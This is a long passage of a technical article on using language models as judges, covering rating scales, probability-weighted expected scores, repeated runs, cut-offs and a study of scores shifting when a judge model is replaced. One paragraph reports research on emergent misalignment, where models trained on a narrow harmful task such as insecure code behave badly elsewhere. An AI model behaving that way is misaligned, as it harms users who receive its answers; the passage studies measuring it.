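| 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

Averaged over both tasks, the two fine scales had a bias of 0.08 and an error of 0.44, compared with 0.15 and 0.55 for the two seven-point scales. The average bias over all designs was only 0.11 points, but the typical error on a single sentence was about half a point.

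The scale could matter much more in some cases. With the same model and prompt, changing the scale shifted the measured toxicity bias by up to 0.93 points, or 15.5% of the range.

### A zero that means "neutral"

Most of that effect comes from the −3 to 3 scale, on which judges appear to have used 0 for "not toxic", as in Jo and colleagues' study. A harmless sentence that should get −3 then gets 0, which converts to 4 on the human scale, or "moderately toxic". Each such mistake adds 3 points, so making it on about one sentence in ten would be enough to produce the average bias of 0.31.

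*A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, a review of survey research, calls qualities "unipolar" if they start at zero, as toxicity does, and "bipolar" if they have a neutral midpoint. Sentiment is bipolar, so a 0 in the middle of the scale makes sense. Judges had the same sentiment bias on a scale from −3 to 3 as on one from 1 to 7. Negative numbers also barely changed the average scores when Kim and colleagues had a judge grade answer quality from −5 to 5.

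People, like the judges, gave higher ratings when the scale included negative numbers. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reported on a representative sample of German adults who rated their success in life on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the numbers ran from 0 to 10, 34% of people chose a value from 0 to 5, but when they ran from −5 to 5, only 13% chose the equivalent values, from −5 to 0.

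Clear instructions reduce the bias. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's averages imply that the toxicity bias on the −3 to 3 scale was about 0.42 with the bare prompt and 0.15 with the long one.

Without the −3 to 3 scale, changing the scale shifts toxicity bias by at most 0.29 points instead of 0.93, and by 0.07 on average instead of 0.19. This affects the paper's conclusion that the choice of model matters most. Changing the model shifted toxicity bias by 0.15 on average, which is less than the average effect of changing the scale when −3 to 3 is included, but about twice that effect when it is left out. For sentiment, the model had the largest effect even with all four scales included.

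The −3 to 3 scale also accounts for much of the coarse scales' disadvantage. When only the ordinary 1-to-7 scale is compared with the fine scales, the gap in bias shrinks by roughly two-thirds (about 0.10 versus 0.08), but the gap in error shrinks by only about a third (0.51 versus 0.44).

### The cost of whole numbers

Rounding can explain most of the remaining gap. An average of ten or fifteen human ratings can be 4.4, but a judge that must answer in whole numbers can only give 4 or 5. Rounding to the nearest whole number adds an error with a variance of about 1/12. If this error is independent of the judge's other errors, and the total error is roughly normal, then

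$$\text{error}_{\text{whole}} \approx \sqrt{\text{error}_{\text{fine}}^2 + \frac{2}{\pi} \cdot \frac{1}{12}}$$

The fine scales had an average error of about 0.325 for sentiment and 0.55 for toxicity. The formula predicts errors of 0.40 and 0.60 on the 1-to-7 scale, and the actual errors were 0.41 and 0.61. This rough calculation suggests that the judges assessed the sentences about equally well on either kind of scale but lost some detail when they reported a whole number.

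The January study compared ranges of numbers, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff changed both the range and the fineness of the scale, which helps explain why the two studies disagree. Raters in the January study could use fractions on every scale, so 0 to 5 was not necessarily coarser than 0 to 100. On toxicity, the one quality both studies measured, the January study found a smaller average gap on 0 to 5 (13.0%) than on 0 to 100 (15.2%), though this rests on 25 items. Vaugrante and Hagendorff, who used whole numbers, found that 0 to 100 did better than 1 to 7.

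The studies also handled human scores differently. In the January study, human raters and judges both switched scales, so either group could have caused a change in agreement. Vaugrante and Hagendorff kept the human scores fixed, which makes changes in the judges easier to see but doesn't show how people would have used the other scales.

### When the order matters more than the score

An evaluator who only wants to rank answers may need a different scale. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 grade summaries from the SummEval benchmark. They measured agreement with human experts by Kendall's rank correlation, which depends on how often the judge and the humans put a pair of summaries in the same order. The correlation was highest on the 1-to-10 scale, at 0.428, compared with 0.383 on 1 to 100 and 0.339 on 1 to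 5. In the January study, however, the 0-to-10 scale came last on SummEval.

Ties probably explain much of this, because GPT-4 gave only whole numbers. When Stureborg and colleagues averaged ten scores per summary, which breaks many ties, the three correlations were 0.397, 0.389 and 0.379, and the 1 to 10 scale no longer had an advantage. They also raised the temperature from 0 to 1 for these runs, so averaging was not the only change.

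The judges made fewer distinctions than the 1-to-100 scale allowed, because they mostly gave scores between 70 and 100 and favoured numbers such as 90 and 95.

A similar problem arises when search engines rank documents by relevance. A model can score each document separately or order the whole list at once, and researchers had generally found that ordering the list worked better. In *Likert or Not*, Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025) found that separate scoring worked almost as well when the scale had enough levels. For many combinations of model and dataset, the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

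### What a yes-or-no grade can recover

*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) also gives a theoretical argument for very coarse scores. It examines when an imperfect judge's scores are enough to rank systems correctly if nobody knows the true scores, assuming an unlimited number of graded answers so that chance plays no part.

Suppose a judge marks answers as correct or incorrect. It passes a correct answer with probability $t$ and an incorrect one with probability $f$. If a share $p$ of a system's answers are really correct, its pass rate is

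$$g = f + p(t - f)$$

A higher pass rate always means a larger share of correct answers if the judge passes correct answers at a higher rate than incorrect ones ($t > f$) and its error rates are the same for every system. This holds even if the judge makes many mistakes.

We can recover the ranking of systems from a judge's grades, but not their true scores. Suppose a judge passes 60% of one system's answers and 50% of another's. If the judge is perfect, these are also the true shares of correct answers. If it passes 70% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, the true shares are 75% and 50%. We can't tell from the grades alone which kind of judge we have, but the first system is ahead in both cases.

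With three levels, even the ranking can be impossible to recover. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers from each of two systems as follows:

| System | Graded 1 | Graded 2 | Graded 3 | Average if the judge is perfect | Average if it gives half of all true 3s a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 30 | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| B | 15 | 65 | 20 | 2.05 | 2.25 |

If the judge is perfect, B is better. If the judge instead gives a 2 to half of the answers that deserve a 3, then 60 of A's answers and 40 of B's deserve a 3, and A is better even though the grades are the same. The judge treats the two systems alike in both cases, and more grades from it wouldn't settle which case is true. Human scores for a sample of the answers could, because they would show how often the judge gives a 2 to an answer that deserves a 3.

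The theorem shows that some rankings cannot be recovered from scores with three or more levels, but it does not imply that such rankings are usually wrong. If one system's scores are far better than another's, any plausible judge would give the same order. In experiments on five benchmarks, Vossler and colleagues found that rankings mostly stayed stable when they changed their assumptions about the judges. The exception was Omni-MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems graded as correct, partly correct or incorrect. There, 95% intervals that allowed only for sampling error contained a system's true rank 54% of the time.

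The guarantee for two-level grades no longer holds if the judge's error rates differ between systems, as they do when it is more likely to pass a wrong answer that is long or neatly formatted. Vossler and colleagues prove a version that allows a judge to favour its own answers, but it needs at least two judges and four systems. A yes-or-no grade also ranks systems only by how often they reach the bar. If the bar is a score of at least 2 and the judge above makes no errors, B wins by 85 answers to 70, although A has more answers that deserve a 3.

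### Choosing a scale

The choice of scale should depend on what the score is for. Yes-or-no grades directly measure how often a system meets a clear standard, and they depend on fewer assumptions about the judge. Telling good answers from slightly better ones requires a scale that has more levels or allows fractions. For a quality that starts at zero, such as toxicity, it is best to avoid negative numbers.

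The evidence is too weak to show which ordinary scale generally agrees best with human raters, and the best choice can depend on the judge. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three of the ten models for sentiment on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on 0 to 100. An evaluator who needs accurate score levels should test the judge they plan to use against human scores on their own task, with many more than 25 items, and settle on one scale before comparing systems.

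Adding a second or third judge will probably help more than choosing a better scale. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged scores from three models using the same prompt and scale, bias fell by 28% for sentiment and 19% for toxicity. Averaging one model's toxicity scores over three scales reduced bias by only about 5% once they excluded the −3 to 3 scale.

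## Reading a fractional score from the judge's probabilities

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A judge that writes 4 may have given 5 almost the same probability or almost none, and the written score doesn't show which. Expected scores use these probabilities to recover some of that detail.

### From probabilities to a score

The evaluation software first reads the probabilities at the point where the judge writes its score, and keeps those of the permitted scores. It then renormalises them, which means dividing each by their total so that they add up to 1. Finally, it multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results. For a 1-to-5 scale, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

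$$E = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \cdot \frac{P(s)}{P(1) + P(2) + P(3) + P(4) + P(5)}$$

Suppose a judge gives answer A a 55% probability of a 4 and a 45% probability of a 5. It gives answer B a 55% probability of a 4 and a 45% probability of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the expected scores differ by almost a full point:

$$E_A = 0.55 \times 4 + 0.45 \times 5 = 4.45$$

$$E_B = 0.55 \times 4 + 0.45 \times 3 = 3.55$$

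Renormalising matters because some of the probability usually goes to tokens that aren't scores, such as the first word of a sentence. If a judge gives 50% to 4, 40% to 5 and 10% to a word, the weighted sum of the scores is 4.0 without renormalising and 4.44 with it.

The method works best when every permitted score is a single token. Some models split 87 into an 8 and a 7, so the probabilities at the first position cover only the first digit. Many providers also return only the most likely tokens, often the top 20, which can leave out part of the distribution on a 100-point scale.

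### The problem G-Eval was meant to solve

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced this weighting for judges of summaries and dialogue. The researchers had noticed that judges often gave most answers the same score, such as 3 on a 1-to-5 scale, which left little variation to compare with human ratings. Judges also mostly gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many answers tied.

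On SummEval, the weighting raised GPT-3.5's average rank correlation with human scores from 0.346 to 0.401. GPT-4's correlation rose much less, from 0.502 to 0.514. OpenAI did not provide GPT-4's token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by running the judge 20 times at a temperature of 1 and counting how often it gave each score.

The weighting lowered GPT-4's Kendall correlation, another measure of rank agreement, from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties, which count as neither right nor wrong. For example, suppose a judge orders 60 pairs of summaries correctly and 20 incorrectly, and ties another 20. If the calculation leaves out the ties, the correlation is (60 − 20)/80, or 0.50. If the judge then breaks the ties and gets 12 right and 8 wrong, the correlation falls to (72 − 28)/100, or 0.44, even though the judge now orders more pairs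 correctly.

### How much of the gain comes from breaking ties

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (March 2025), Wang, Zhang and Choi tested expected scores on pairs of answers with a known preferred answer. They used 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for models that predict human preferences, and 1,132 from MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous. A judge earned one point for choosing the preferred answer, half a point for a tie and nothing for choosing the other answer. The judges were GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

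The mean of the judge's distribution was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases, across different judges, prompts, datasets and ways of comparing answers. When judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, without writing any reasoning, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

Almost all of this gain came from ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the expected scores favoured the right answer 72% of the time. Since a tie already earns half a point, breaking these ties adds about

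$$0.17 \times (0.72 - 0.50) = 0.037$$

or 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs and the expected scores got 69% of those right, which accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points. Breaking the ties at random would have added nothing, so the probabilities contain real information about which answer is better.

Simply giving the judge a finer scale didn't work as well. When GPT-4o scored from 1 to 99, its most likely scores tied on 20% of pairs, up from 17% on the coarser scale, and their accuracy fell to 81.7%. A preference for certain round numbers could explain this. An evaluator who needs whole numbers can instead round the expected score on the fine scale. Rounding gave 86.5% accuracy, compared with 86.7% without it.

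### Why written reasoning narrows the distribution

Expected scores helped much less when the judge explained its verdict before scoring. On RewardBench, expected scores beat the most likely scores by an average of 7.4 points across the four judges without reasoning, and by 2.3 points with it. Reasoning also concentrated the probabilities, with the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution falling from about 10% of the scale to 4%.

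The likely reason is that the explanation largely settles the score. Before it writes anything, a judge may give 4 and 5 similar probabilities. If its explanation then dwells on a missing detail, nearly all the probability may go to 4, while an explanation that praised the answer's clarity might have led to 5. The full distribution averages over every explanation $r$ that the judge might write:

$$P(s) = \sum_r P(r) \, P(s \mid r)$$

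A single run with reasoning shows only $P(s \mid r)$ for the one explanation the judge wrote. G-Eval describes its method as using "chain of thought" (reasoning written out step by step), but it largely avoids this problem because the model writes a list of evaluation steps from the task description and the criterion before it sees any answer, and then gives only a score.

Leaving out the reasoning usually made the smaller judges worse when they had to name the better of two answers instead of scoring them. Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for grading, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. Wang, Zhang and Choi used only one reasoning prompt for each way of comparing answers and did not test long reasoning, so their results don't settle how expected scores would work with today's reasoning models.

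### When scores and comparisons contradict each other

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) uses expected scores to make a judge more consistent with itself. It describes two kinds of contradiction.

A score-comparison inconsistency occurs when a judge's scores conflict with its pairwise verdict. For example, it may give answer A a 4 and answer B a 3, but pick B when comparing the two directly. Equal scores also conflict with a verdict that names a winner. A transitivity inconsistency occurs when pairwise verdicts on three or more answers conflict with each other. For example, the judge may pick A over B, B over C and C over A, or it may tie A with B and B with C but not A with C.

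To reduce the first kind, TrustJudge has the judge score on a finer scale, such as 100 points instead of 5, then computes the expected score and converts it back to the original range. To reduce the second, it runs each comparison in both orders and adds up the probabilities before choosing a verdict. Suppose that when A comes first, A has a 70% chance of winning, B has 20% and a tie has 10%. When B comes first, A has 40%, B has 50% and a tie has 10%. The usual method records one win each and calls the result a tie. TrustJudge chooses A, because the totals are 110 for A, 70 for B and 20 for a tie.

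The table shows how often contradictions occurred on questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The middle columns give the share of pairs in which scores and comparisons conflicted, and the last column gives the share of five-answer groups with a transitivity inconsistency.

| Judge | Conflicts, whole-number scores | Conflicts, G-Eval-style scores | Conflicts, TrustJudge | Inconsistent groups, usual method → TrustJudge |
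|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 29.5% | 29.2% | 54.7% → 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% | 24.3% → 6.0% |

Most of TrustJudge's reduction in score conflicts comes from G-Eval's older idea of weighting scores by their probabilities. A G-Eval-style weighted sum, without renormalising, achieved 74% to 95% of TrustJudge's improvement, depending on the judge. In a separate test with three smaller judges and eight types of task, the G-Eval-style scores did slightly better overall, with an average conflict rate of 20.1% compared with 20.6% for TrustJudge.

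Conflicts can become less frequent without the scores becoming more accurate. Equal scores always conflict with a comparison that picks a winner, so breaking ties with a coin toss would remove about half of these conflicts, though it would also create one wherever the comparison was a tie. Fractional scores rarely tie, so some of the improvement could come just from having fewer ties. TrustJudge's scores were closer than GPT-4o's ordinary scores to the human-checked scores in 50.3% of cases on the 5-point scale and 55.6% on the 100-point scale, a much smaller advantage than you would expect from the conflict rates.

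The evidence for combining probabilities before choosing a winner is stronger. Wang, Zhang and Choi used Llama-3.1-8B to compare this method with taking the most likely verdict in each order. Combining the probabilities raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. Random tie-breaking could not have produced this gain, because their scoring already gave half a point for a tie.

The scoring formula in the TrustJudge paper is worth checking before use. As printed, it applies softmax to the probabilities, but it should apply it to their logarithms. Softmax exponentiates numbers and rescales them to add up to 1, so applying it to probabilities flattens the distribution. Answers A and B from the first example would score 3.30 and 3.12 instead of 4.45 and 3.55, and on a 100-point scale every answer would score close to the middle. The surrounding text refers to logits, the unnormalised numbers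 that softmax normally takes, so this may just be a notation error.

### Averaging repeated scores

Calculating an expected score requires the judge's probabilities, which some providers don't offer. The usual substitute is to run the judge several times and average its scores. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025), for example, uses 20 runs at a temperature of 1, as G-Eval did with GPT-4.

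Running the judge even five times can help. In June 2025, *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* compared several ways of scoring BiGGen Bench answers against human ratings. This table shows how each method's scores correlated with those ratings when the prompt included a reference answer and a full rubric, and the judge wrote feedback before its score.

| Method | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
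| One run, always taking the most likely token | 0.635 | 0.593 |
| Most common score in five runs | 0.647 | 0.625 |
| Median of five runs | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| Mean of five runs | 0.666 | 0.641 |

The mean probably did best because it can fall between two whole numbers. If a judge gives three 4s and two 5s, the mean is 4.4, but the median and the most common score are both 4.

Averaging repeated runs also has an advantage over reading the probabilities after a single explanation, because each run can produce a different explanation. This may be why averaging helped GPT-4o about equally with written feedback (a gain of 0.031) and without it (0.028), whereas reasoning removed much of the benefit of expected scores in Wang, Zhang and Choi's study. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different data and measures.

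The drawback is sampling noise. Five runs each are enough to tell answers A and B from the first example apart, because A never scores below 4 and B never scores above it. Their averages tie only if all ten scores are 4, which happens about 0.3% of the time. Noise matters more when two answers are closer. If one has a 45% chance of a 5, the other has a 55% chance, and both otherwise get a 4, their expected scores are 4.45 and 4.55. Averaging five runs ranks them correctly only 50% of the time, ties them 23% of the time and reverses them 26% of the time. Using the exact probabilities would always rank the second answer higher.

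### Does a finer score measure more finely?

A fractional score is only as accurate as the judge's probabilities. Suppose 55% of people would give an answer a 4 and 45% would give it a 5, for an average of 4.45. If the judge puts 95% on the 4 and 5% on the 5, its expected score is 4.05. Such scores may still rank answers correctly, but a gap of 0.1 between two of them doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in human ratings.

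Wang, Zhang and Choi converted each pair of score distributions into a predicted strength of preference and compared it with the share of human raters who preferred each answer on MT-Bench. For GPT-4o, the average squared error was 0.097 with expected scores and 0.145 with the most likely scores. The judge's probabilities therefore contain some information about how divided people are. This evidence is indirect, because the comparison doesn't test whether expected scores match the levels that people would give.

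Expected scores can also make a bias easier to see in the results. Suppose a judge's preference for headings raises the score of one of two equally good answers from 4.1 to 4.2. The two answers would tie at 4 with whole-number scores, but with fractional scores the answer with headings wins every time, as it would in a pairwise comparison.

Another test of fine-grained grades is whether a judge repeats them. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (August 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues had seven judges grade whether scientific sentences claimed more than the evidence supported. Even with the temperature set to 0 and a fixed provider for each judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same sentence the same grade only 41.2% of the time.

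The table shows all seven judges. "Usable cut-offs" counts the places where the researchers could divide a judge's grades to get meaningfully different decisions, so a higher number means finer grading. The last column shows how often a judge noticed an edit that made a sentence overclaim, such as changing "some" to "all". To compare the judges fairly, the researchers set each judge's cut-off so that at least 90% of harmless edits left its verdict unchanged.

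| Judge | Usable cut-offs | Same grade when repeated | Overclaims noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 41% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9 | 68% | 25% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 7 | 83% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6 | 100% | 41% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6 | 97% | 9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4 | 96% | 31% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 2 | 98% | 17% |

The three judges with the finest-grained grades repeated them least often, partly because a judge that uses more grades has more chances to pick a different one. The judge that repeated itself least was also the best at noticing overclaims, while Llama 4 Scout almost always repeated its grades but missed nine overclaims in ten. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict also stayed the same on 92% of harmless edits, so most of the changes in its grades were probably too small to affect a decision. Its last digit was unreliable, but its grades still gave more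 useful information than those of the steadier judges.

The judges wrote out these grades, and expected scores might be more repeatable. If two adjacent grades have probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, a tiny numerical difference between runs can swap them and change the written grade by a whole step. On a scale with steps of 1, the expected score would change by only 0.002. Chen and colleagues did not test this because not all providers share the probabilities.

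### Turning a fractional score into a yes or no

Evaluators often apply a cut-off to a fractional score and report how many answers fall on one side of it. Researchers use this method to measure how often emergent misalignment occurs. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. A judge scores the model's answers for alignment, and researchers count those with low scores as misaligned.

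*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a typical scoring procedure. GPT-4o gives each answer a score from 0 to 100 for alignment, meaning how well the answer fits human values, helpfulness and safety. It gives a second score for coherence, which researchers use to exclude nonsense that might look misaligned. Both are expected scores, or averages weighted by the judge's probabilities. For example, if the judge gives 30 a probability of 60% and 40 a probability of 40%, the answer scores 34. The paper credits this weighting to a 2025 study, although G-Eval had used the same idea two years earlier.

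The paper's formula does not renormalise the probabilities. If the judge gives 90% to a score of 40 and 10% to tokens that aren't scores, the sum is 36 instead of 40. This could matter here because the error always makes an answer look more misaligned.

A cut-off also discards much of the detail that the weighting recovered. Suppose answers below 35 count as misaligned. The answer that scored 34 would count, but if the two probabilities were 45% and 55%, it would score 35.5 and would not. If many answers score near the cut-off, a small change in the judge or the cut-off could change the reported rate a lot, so the rate is worth reporting at several cut-offs.

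The expected score can also hide a wide split in the judge's probabilities. An answer with a 50% probability of scoring 0 and a 50% probability of scoring 80 has an expected score of 40, the same as an answer that is certain to score 40. If scores below 35 count as misaligned, neither answer does. To estimate how often the judge would call an answer misaligned, it makes more sense to add up the probabilities of all scores below the cut-off, which gives 50% for the first answer and zero for the second.

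Comparing judges at different cut-offs can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues prove that one judge can detect more real changes than another at the chosen cut-offs and still be worse overall. Suppose one judge detects 90% of real changes but keeps its verdict on only 10% of harmless edits, while another detects 10% and keeps its verdict on 95%. If the second judge's cut-off were moved until it also detected 90% of real changes, it might keep its verdict on 15% of harmless edits, more than the first judge's 10%, which would make it the better judge.

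## A judge update that gave 93 percent of proposals the same score

Changing the model behind the judge can make scores incomparable, even if the scale, prompt and cut-off stay the same. Evaluators often have to change models because providers retire old ones. Mistral, a French AI company, released Mistral-Small 3.2 in June 2025 and by the end of April 2026 was directing new users to its successor. *Pinned and Still Unstable* dropped a planned comparison of two Gemini judges because the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study.

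Zhang and Yang's *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (October 2026) measures how three such replacements affected the scores of a fixed set of research proposals. It tests the common assumption that newer judges are simply stricter.

The proposals come from machine-learning papers submitted to ICLR, a large conference. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model extract each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results. They labelled each proposal by how sound the conference's reviewers had found the paper. The labels are imperfect because the reviewers had seen results that the judges had not.

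Zhang and Yang used 348 proposals of this kind. They set aside 48 as "anchors" for checking the judges: 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 they call natural. The other 300 formed the pool. All six judges were open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the researchers could freeze exact copies. They preregistered the study, fixing the prompts and main analyses for each stage before any judge produced scores for that stage.

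### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang describe the score that version $v$ of a judge gives to proposal $x$ as

$$s_v(x) = g_v(w_v \cdot z(x) + b_v)$$

Here $z(x)$ lists the judge's assessments of the proposal on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty, and $w_v$ gives the weight of each criterion. The offset $b_v$ is the judge's general leniency. The function $g_v$ turns the total into a reported score, as the cut points do in the threshold model.

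If only $b_v$ changes, the origin of the scale has moved, so all scores move in the same direction and the proposals stay in the same order. The fix is to recalibrate by using proposals that both versions have scored to work out a conversion from old scores to new ones.

Changing the weights a judge gives each criterion can change the order of the proposals. Suppose proposal A has 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, while B has 5 and 8. A judge that weights soundness at 0.7 and novelty at 0.3 scores A at 6.8 and B at 5.9. If a new judge swaps the weights, A gets 5.2 and B gets 7.1. No table can convert the old scores to new ones, because proposals with the same old score can get different new scores. A proposal with 6.8 on both criteria scores 6.8 under either judge, while A drops from 6.8 to 5.2. The evaluator has to rescore the old proposals with the new judge or keep using the old one.

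If $g_v$ becomes almost flat, the judge gives nearly everything the same score. Recalibration cannot separate tied scores, so the evaluator should withhold the judge.

### The Mistral replacement

The table compares each new judge with the old one. Shifts are in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. The "clean–flawed gap" is how far apart the judge scored the clean and flawed anchors, relative to the spread within each group.

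| Replacement | Average shift on the pool | Clean–flawed gap, old → new | Tied pairs | Rank correlation, old with new | Top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 18% | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 → 3.92 | 26% | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 86% | 0.18 | 59% |

In release notes reprinted by Ollama, Mistral describes version 3.2 as a "minor update" that improves instruction following and function calling, reduces repetition errors, and should "match or slightly improve" on 3.1 elsewhere. When used to judge proposals, however, it gave 93% of them the same score. An evaluator who tracked only the average score would have seen a moderate rise.

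The ties follow from 93% of proposals sharing one score, since the chance that two proposals both have that score is about 0.93², or 86%. Because of the ties, the judge's scores had little effect on which proposals made the top 30%. At most 7% of proposals can have scored above the common value, so at least 23 of every 30 places were filled by applying the tie-breaking rule to tied proposals. The update replaced 59% of the old selection, not much less than the 70% that choosing proposals at random would have replaced on average.

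The 59% is the least certain of these figures, partly because the old judge, Mistral-Small 3.1, was already noisy. When it scored the pool a second time, 38% of its top 30% changed. A later analysis of the 220 proposals that all six judges had scored also implies that the update replaced only about 34% of the selection, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two numbers. The new judge changed only 2.7% of its selection on a second run. It looked very reliable because it kept giving the same score and the tie-breaking rule kept choosing the same proposals.

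### Ruling out simpler explanations

Zhang and Yang found no software fault that could explain the identical scores. All 252 outputs they checked parsed correctly, had ordinary lengths and showed no sign of repeated text.

The judge also seems to have read the proposals, since it wrote a specific rationale for each one, and pairs of rationales shared on average only about 5% of their three-word sequences. In a separate test, the researchers asked for a list of defects without a score. Mistral-Small 3.2 listed an average of 8.75 defects for flawed anchors and 8.0 for clean ones, a difference of 0.55 SD. Its predecessor listed slightly more defects for the clean anchors than for the flawed ones.

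Zhang and Yang conclude that the judge could still tell proposals apart and had only stopped converting its assessments into scores properly. The defect lists are weak evidence for this, because with 12 proposals in each group, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to 1.4 SD. The rationales had also changed. When another model compared the old and new rationales for proposals whose score had moved by at least a point, it found the same underlying assessment in only 16% of Mistral's pairs.

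Next, the researchers varied the temperature and the prompt's wording. The table gives results for the 48 anchors. The new judge's ranges cover temperatures of 0, 0.6 and 1.0. The old judge ran only at 0.6.

| Judge and prompt | Spread of scores (SD) | Share with the most common score | Clean–flawed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2, original prompt | 0.31–0.35 | 88–90% | 0.24–0.57 |
| 3.2, paraphrased prompt | 0.45–0.55 | 50–73% | 0.92–1.64 |
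| 3.1, original prompt | 0.94 | 42% | 0.73 |
| 3.1, paraphrased prompt | 0.87 | 60% | 1.17 |

Changing the temperature made almost no difference. Mistral recommends 0.15 for this model (Willison, 2025, *Mistral-Small 3.2*), which is between two of the settings that failed. Paraphrasing the prompt helped much more. The scores were still bunched, but the gap between clean and flawed proposals rose to about the old judge's level, so the few scores the judge used carried more information.

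The collapse didn't occur when the judges reviewed code. Zhang and Yang gave them 24 correct Python solutions and 24 with a planted bug. Mistral-Small 3.2 was much more lenient than 3.1, averaging 6.83 compared with 5.04, but only 31% of its scores fell on one value, and it separated good code from bad almost as well as 3.1 did. The failure therefore depends on the combination of model, prompt and task, and a judge that passes a check on code may still fail on proposals.

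### A uniform shift and a changed order

The new Qwen judge was more lenient than the old one by 0.23 standard deviations on weak proposals, 0.37 on middling ones and 0.41 on strong ones, which is close to a uniform shift in scores. A linear conversion fitted on 80 proposals removed about 81% of the average gap between the versions' scores.

The new Gemma judge was 0.80 SD stricter on weak proposals but 0.43 SD more lenient on strong ones. These changes nearly cancelled, so its average moved by only 0.11 SD. The same kind of conversion removed about 25% of that gap. The new judge also ranked the proposals differently, which was probably an improvement, since its scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. An evaluator would want to use it, but would have to rescore the old proposals first.

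Conversions reduced the spread of the differences between old and new scores by less than 8% in both families, so they did little for individual proposals. Zhang and Yang take this to mean that the new judges changed in more than leniency. That is convincing for Gemma, because two independent measurements of each proposal's difference correlated at 0.81. For Qwen the correlation was only 0.25, so much of the spread was random variation between runs, which no conversion could remove.

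### Real facts and placebo facts

Two versions of a judge might score a proposal differently because one has more information about its subject. If so, giving both the same facts should bring their scores closer. Zhang and Yang tested this on Qwen and Gemma by attaching a packet of about six facts to each proposal. They also made placebo packets of true statements about the research area that gave no information about the proposal itself. For a proposal on contextual bandits (a simple kind of reinforcement learning), the real packet included the name of the algorithm the proposal would modify, while the placebo packet included an explanation of reinforcement learning.

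| Gap between old and new judge (SD) | No packet | Real facts | Placebo facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (80 proposals) | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Gemma (48 proposals) | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The placebo packets narrowed the gap at least as much as the real ones. Without the placebos, the researchers might have credited the facts with an effect that came from adding a block of text in a certain format. The formatting effect is clear only for Qwen, because the interval for Gemma includes zero. The test also provides little evidence about the effect of more useful information, because the researchers deliberately left evaluations out of the packets, which touched on only about 5% of the weaknesses that reviewers had identified.

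Another test attached a list of defects from a different proposal to the one being graded. This lowered the old Qwen judge's scores for clean proposals by 0.95 points and the new one's by 0.30. An update can therefore also change how easily irrelevant but authoritative text sways a judge.

### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on anchors before it scores anything important, which takes about 200 calls. The evaluator scores the anchors several times with both the old and new judges, then asks three questions in order.

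| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has resolution collapsed? | Over half the scores share one value, or the clean–flawed gap is below 0.30 | Withhold the new judge |
| Has the order changed? | The versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself on a second run | Rescore, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin moved? | Accept-or-reject decisions differ on more than 10% of anchors | Recalibrate |

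The share of identical scores is the most dependable warning sign. Mistral gave the same score 93% of the time, far above the 50% limit. Its clean–flawed gap of 0.24 was so close to the limit for that check that it triggered the warning in only 51% of simulated anchor sets.

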